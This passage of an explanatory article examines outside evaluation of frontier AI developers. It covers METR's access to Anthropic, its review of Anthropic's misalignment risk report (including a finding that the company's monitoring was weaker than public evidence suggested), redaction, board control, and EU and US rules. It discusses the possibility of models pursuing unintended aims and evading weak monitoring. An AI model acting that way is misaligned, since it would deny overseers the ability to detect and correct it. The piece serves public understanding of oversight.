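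Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

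Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The team has similar access but less power, because bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot remove them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence, and only authority that Anthropic could revoke.

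METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but friendships can also make people reluctant to write a harsh report.

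Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and the ban on vetoes partly answers the criticism. The objection about authority still stands, because METR can say publicly that a model is dangerous but cannot delay its release.

### What METR found

On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which gives some indication of how much an outsider can learn. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

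METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Why the review found the risk to be low matters more than the finding itself. If good safeguards kept the risk low, the finding might also hold for the next model. A finding that depends on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each more capable model, and Anthropic was releasing new ones within weeks. The review therefore has the kind of expiry condition that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state.

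METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous and uses tests that would expose a dangerous model half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing,

*remaining chance of danger = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%*

The chance would fall to about 1% with tests that catch 95% of dangerous models. The evaluator could write "we found no sign of danger" in both cases, so a board needs to ask how likely the tests were to catch a dangerous model.

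The most useful discovery depended on private access. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic similarly told the public in August that AI had sped up its own research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader might have taken it to mean a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

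METR made that comparison while preparing a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, not just the narrow categories announced in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster.

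That is a reasonable motive, since publishing methods for faster AI research could increase the danger being assessed, but it leaves the public with little means of checking the conclusion. METR reduced the problem by disclosing the redactions and listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most of the auditors in New York or Brussels have offered less.

Anthropic's directors need not accept the same limits. Sharing secrets with a company's own board does not disclose them to rivals, so the committee in the fourth layer should receive the unredacted version. It should also compare managers' public statements with what they told the assessors.

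### Who controls the board

Whether that committee would act on a bad report depends partly on who elects its members and can replace them, even if they are independent directors.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls the election of its directors. His shares carry more votes than ordinary ones and gave him about 61% of the total, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement. A board committee could meet every formal test of independence, but if it wanted to stop one of his products, its members would know he could remove them at the next election. He might never do so, but directors can anticipate what a controlling shareholder wants.

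Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (*Fortune*, 2026), which examined the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, reports that the seven founders hold a single share, through a joint company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose that control if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

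A committee of the trust's directors could therefore oppose the founders without fear of being voted out by them. This protects the fourth layer, but with limits. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so the committee's protection depends on the rules for amending it. Trustees without shares have little financial reason to favour profit over safety, but they also lose no money if they oversee the company carelessly. Outside shareholders do lose money when oversight is careless, but they will have almost no say in it.

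Control of the board also leaves open who can stop a release. OpenAI made this clearer in 2025, when it restructured under terms negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, can require safeguards and halt a release. The other signatories could give their committees the same power through a board resolution. Without that power, a committee that received an alarming audit could demand repairs, but the model might already be in use by the time the committee met again.

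### What the law adds

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public authority power over these models. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each of these models, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for evaluators and found none.

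OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this commitment, and Meta refused to sign any of it. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but can propose another way to meet them.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Unlike METR at Anthropic, these experts would work for a client that can stop the model from being sold.

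American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far third parties were involved in evaluating it, though the law doesn't require any such involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and also doesn't require an audit. Illinois is the only state that has mandated audits, starting in 2028.

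SB 53 could still give the White House accord some force. A developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer included the accord's four layers in its framework, California's attorney general could sue it for neglecting them. But $1 million is only 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and a developer can avoid this liability by leaving the accord out of its framework.
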